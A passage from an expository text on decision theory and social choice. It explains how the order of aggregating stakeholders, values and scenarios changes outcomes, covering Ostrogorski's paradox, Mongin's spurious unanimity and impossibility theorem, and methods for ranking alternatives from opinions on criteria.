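| Stakeholder 3 | y | y | y | y |
| Majority of stakeholders | x | y | y | |

If she merges the values first, x wins because two of the three stakeholders favour it. If she merges the stakeholders first, y wins because it is ahead on two of the three values. Taking a majority at each step ignores the size of the margin. Stakeholders 1 and 2 each favour x by two values to one, while stakeholder 3 favours y by three to none, but merging the values first then gives each stakeholder one equal vote. Counting all nine judgements together gives y a lead of five to four.

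Political scientists call a more extreme case, which needs five stakeholders, Ostrogorski's paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties. If we add one stakeholder who favours x on the second and third values only, and another who favours y on every value, x wins by three stakeholders to two, although y wins by three to two on each value. A party could likewise win an election while most voters prefer its opponent on each issue.

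Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, describe a related problem in courts, where a majority of judges can accept each premise of a legal argument while a majority rejects its conclusion. Suppose a defendant is liable only if a contract was valid and she broke it. One judge accepts both points, the second accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that she broke it. A majority accepts each point, but only one judge thinks she is liable. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no reasonable way of combining judgements on connected propositions avoids all such inconsistencies.

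The order of merging should depend on what the stakeholders contribute. If they are residents with different priorities, merging the values first respects each resident's view of how the values trade off. If they are experts, each may know about only one value, so it makes sense to settle the ranking on that value before weighing it against others, as the consultants did in the nuclear siting study.

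Grouping sources of a single kind can also change the result. Bouyssou and colleagues describe 26 voters, half in a town and half in the countryside, who use a French-style election in which the top two candidates go to a second round. Candidate a wins in the town by beating c in the second round, and in the countryside by beating b. But if all 26 vote together, a gets 8 first-round votes and the other two get 9 each, so a is eliminated. An analyst who first combined each area's rankings would therefore recommend a candidate who loses the joint election.

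### Agreement for opposite reasons

The orders conflict more sharply when stakeholders disagree about probabilities. The table gives the utilities of a project compared with doing nothing, on a scale that lets the analyst add them across people.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | +5 | −10 | +2 |
| Shopkeepers | −10 | +5 | +2 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | |

The farmers give scenario 1 a probability of 0.8, and the shopkeepers give scenario 2 a probability of 0.8. Each group therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the analyst merges the scenarios first, everyone supports the project. If she merges the stakeholders first, she gets a loss of 5 in both scenarios and rejects the project whatever the probabilities. Economists call the first order *ex ante* and the second *ex post*, because the first evaluates each person's prospects before anyone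 knows the scenario.

No shared probability could support this unanimity, because the farmers expect to gain only if scenario 1 has a probability above 2/3, and the shopkeepers only if its probability is below 1/3. The earlier example of Ann and Bob's reform had the same structure.

Mongin (2015) named such agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In his example, a poor country considers a bridge to a richer neighbour, and an international organisation will pay for it. Some citizens want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and techniques. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. All of them want the bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

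Some algebra shows how this happens. Suppose plan a leads to outcome c if event E occurs and to c′ otherwise, while plan b does the reverse. For a person with probability P and utility U, the expected utility of a minus that of b is

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)]

One person thinks E is likely and prefers c, while another thinks E is unlikely and prefers c′. Both factors are positive for the first person and negative for the second, so the product is positive for both, and both choose a. Mongin shows that if events can be divided as finely as one likes, as Savage's theory requires, such cases are unavoidable once two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

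Mongin argues that the analyst shouldn't count this agreement because she needs reasons, and preferences alone don't provide them. A preference may be a mere taste, or the person who holds it may have overlooked important consequences. She must therefore look at the individuals' own reasons, which conflict when the agreement is spurious. Mongin doesn't infer that she should prefer the opposite option. In the farmers' case, the argument against the project also requires the assumption that she can add the farmers' utilities to the shopkeepers'.

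### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Harsanyi's theorem assumes lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. In 1995 Mongin showed that the argument fails when people have their own probabilities. Suppose the individuals and an observer who ranks plans for the group all satisfy Savage's axioms. Under some technical conditions on how the individuals differ, the observer can't satisfy the strong Pareto condition from Harsanyi's theorem. If she only has to follow unanimous strict preferences, the result is some form of dictatorship, in which her probabilities or her utilities are those of a single individual.

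The farmers and shopkeepers show why the strong condition fails. When a project affects only the farmers, the shopkeepers are indifferent, so the observer has to accept it exactly when the farmers do. This holds even where a small change in the odds would alter the farmers' answer, so she must give scenario 1 their probability of 0.8. By the same reasoning, projects that affect only the shopkeepers require her to give it a probability of 0.2, and she can't do both.

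Baccelli and Pivato note that the result also challenges the usual way of judging institutions outside town planning, such as financial markets. Two people may trade a share because each is sure the other is wrong about its price, so both expect to gain even though they can't both be right.

Mongin reports that most writers still require the observer to be rational and give up the Pareto condition. That seems right for the project, since the town would impose a loss on one group or the other. It is less obviously right for a private bet. Two friends who each pay a small fee to bet on a race will together lose money, yet many people would let them. An *ex ante* rule has more appeal when each person chooses a risk for herself and harms nobody else.

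A milder response is to respect a unanimous preference only when people also agree on the probabilities and utilities behind it. Mongin shows that this avoids the impossibility and allows rules without a dictator. But he also finds that agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, and put it back. Each sees only her own ball and reports whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even.

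If both people report that an odd total is more likely, an analyst who knows the set-up should conclude that the total is even. Someone who draws a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, so the total is probably one. Someone who draws a black ball thinks the total is probably zero. Two reports of "odd" therefore mean that both people drew white balls and the total is two. Averaging their probabilities would put the chance of an even total at 10%, when it is actually certain.

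If the two hear each other's reports, both work this out and change their answers. An analyst who gets probabilities from several experts should therefore let them exchange information before she combines their estimates. Mongin's example also shows that she shouldn't rely on an average just because the experts agree.

### When both orders agree

Mongin and Pivato give a positive result in *Ranking Multidimensional Alternatives and Uncertain Prospects*. They write each alternative as a matrix, which for a group facing uncertainty can have a row for each scenario and a column for each person. They first rank the rows and the columns, then require that replacing a row or a column with a better one improves the matrix. The ranking of matrices must therefore agree with *ex post* judgements about what happens to everyone in a scenario and with *ex ante* judgements about one person's prospects.

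With suitable continuity and enough variety among the alternatives, these requirements lead to additive formulas. If the same ranking of rows applies in every scenario, the value of a matrix takes the form

V(x) = sum, over every scenario s and person i, of pₛ × uᵢ(xₛᵢ)

Here xₛᵢ is what person i gets in scenario s. The analyst can add across people first or across scenarios first and get the same total. But pₛ doesn't depend on the person, so everyone must weigh the scenarios the same way. The farmers and shopkeepers weigh them differently, which is why their example has two answers.

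Mongin and Pivato don't assume that anyone maximises expected utility. They derive the sums from the requirement that both kinds of judgement fit together. Rejecting expected utility theory is therefore not enough to avoid Harsanyi's conclusion, and someone who doubts it has to reject one of the two kinds of judgement or the way they combine. The result also covers cases in which some combinations of entries are impossible, as they often are in real decisions. In the 2015 version, they describe it as apparently the strongest existing form of Harsanyi's theorem.

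An analyst concerned with equality may judge a group by its worst-off member, and her ranking of plans can then depend on whether she combines scenarios or people first. Suppose one plan gives two people scores of 100 and 0 in one scenario and 0 and 100 in another, and everyone considers the scenarios equally likely. A second plan gives both people 40 in either scenario. If she averages over scenarios first, each person expects 50 from the first plan and 40 from the second, so the first plan ranks higher. If she takes the lowest score within each scenario first, the first plan gets 0 and the second gets 40, so the second ranks higher. The order matters even though everyone agrees on the probabilities, because she takes the lowest score instead of adding the scores.

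### Values under several scenarios

A single client who judges plans on several values under several scenarios has only one set of probabilities, so she avoids spurious unanimity. If she also adds scores and uses the same weights in every scenario, she gets the same result whether she combines values or scenarios first. But her weights may vary by scenario. For example, safety may matter more to her when the river rises fast than when it rises slowly.

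Suppose she thinks the river is equally likely to rise slowly or fast. She gives cost a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2 in the slow scenario, and reverses the weights in the fast one. Plan x scores 100 on cost and 0 on safety in the slow scenario, and the reverse in the fast one. Plan y scores 60 on both values in both scenarios. Merging the values first gives x 80 and y 60 in each scenario, so x wins. Merging the scenarios first gives x an average of 50 on each value and y 60, so y wins whatever weights she then uses.

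Merging the values first is right if she means what she says about the weights, because averaging over scenarios first hides that x does well on safety exactly when she cares about it most. Alternatively, she can combine both dimensions in one step, as with other dependent sources. Theodor Stewart, Simon French and Jesus Rios proposed something similar in 2013 for strategic planning. They treat each combination of a scenario and a criterion as a "metacriterion", so that a client can express different preferences about safety in a slow flood and in a fast one. This requires more questions, since five values and four scenarios make twenty metacriteria.

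Planners don't always want probabilities. In Paul Goodwin and George Wright's 2001 method, the client scores each strategy on every objective in every scenario, then looks for a strategy that performs well across the scenarios. One way to formalise that search is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best score available in the same scenario. Among the flood plans, b has a maximum regret of 90 and the others have 100, so b wins narrowly. This rule requires gaps to be comparable across scenarios, and adding or removing a plan can change the result.

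Merging too early can also hide an alternative, as it did with Alice's option of reserving a ticket. Colorni and Tsoukiàs had already combined the price of the ticket with the reward for attending in her original three rankings. They note that these could be separate values, and that Alice may not want one to compensate for the other.

### Ranking alternatives from opinions about criteria

Stakeholders sometimes disagree about which criteria matter, although they agree on which alternatives meet them. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri, 2025) studies this case, using the choice of a voting rule as its example. Each of seven rules satisfies or fails each of six criteria, such as always choosing a Condorcet winner. Three voters rank the criteria but not the rules themselves.

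Suzuki and colleagues compare two methods that Hannu Nurmi had suggested informally. Both first use Borda's rule to merge the voters' rankings of the criteria. The first method then goes down the merged list, removing the alternatives that fail each criterion, and stops before none is left. The second gives each alternative the total Borda points of the criteria it satisfies.

In their example, both methods choose Kemeny's rule and Copeland's rule, which ranks alternatives by their results in pairwise contests. The methods differ more lower in the ranking. Dodgson's rule, also based on pairwise majorities, satisfies three criteria and gets 30 points under the second method, ahead of approval voting with 22. But it fails monotonicity, the top criterion in the merged list, so extending the first method to a full ranking puts it last. Suzuki and colleagues propose such an extension, which ranks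 each alternative by how many criteria it satisfies, counting from the top of the list, before it fails one. They prove that it is the only method satisfying a set of five axioms.

With the first method, the order of merging can change the result. Suppose plan x satisfies criteria 1 and 2, and plan y satisfies only criterion 3. Three voters rank the criteria 1, 3, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. If first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points, criterion 3 gets 7 points, criterion 1 gets 6 and criterion 2 gets 5, so the first method chooses y. But if each voter first applies her ranking to the plans, the first two voters choose x and the third chooses y, so x wins by majority.

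The second method gives x 11 points and y 7. The totals are the same if the analyst first works out each voter's points for the plans and then adds them up, because the method uses only addition.
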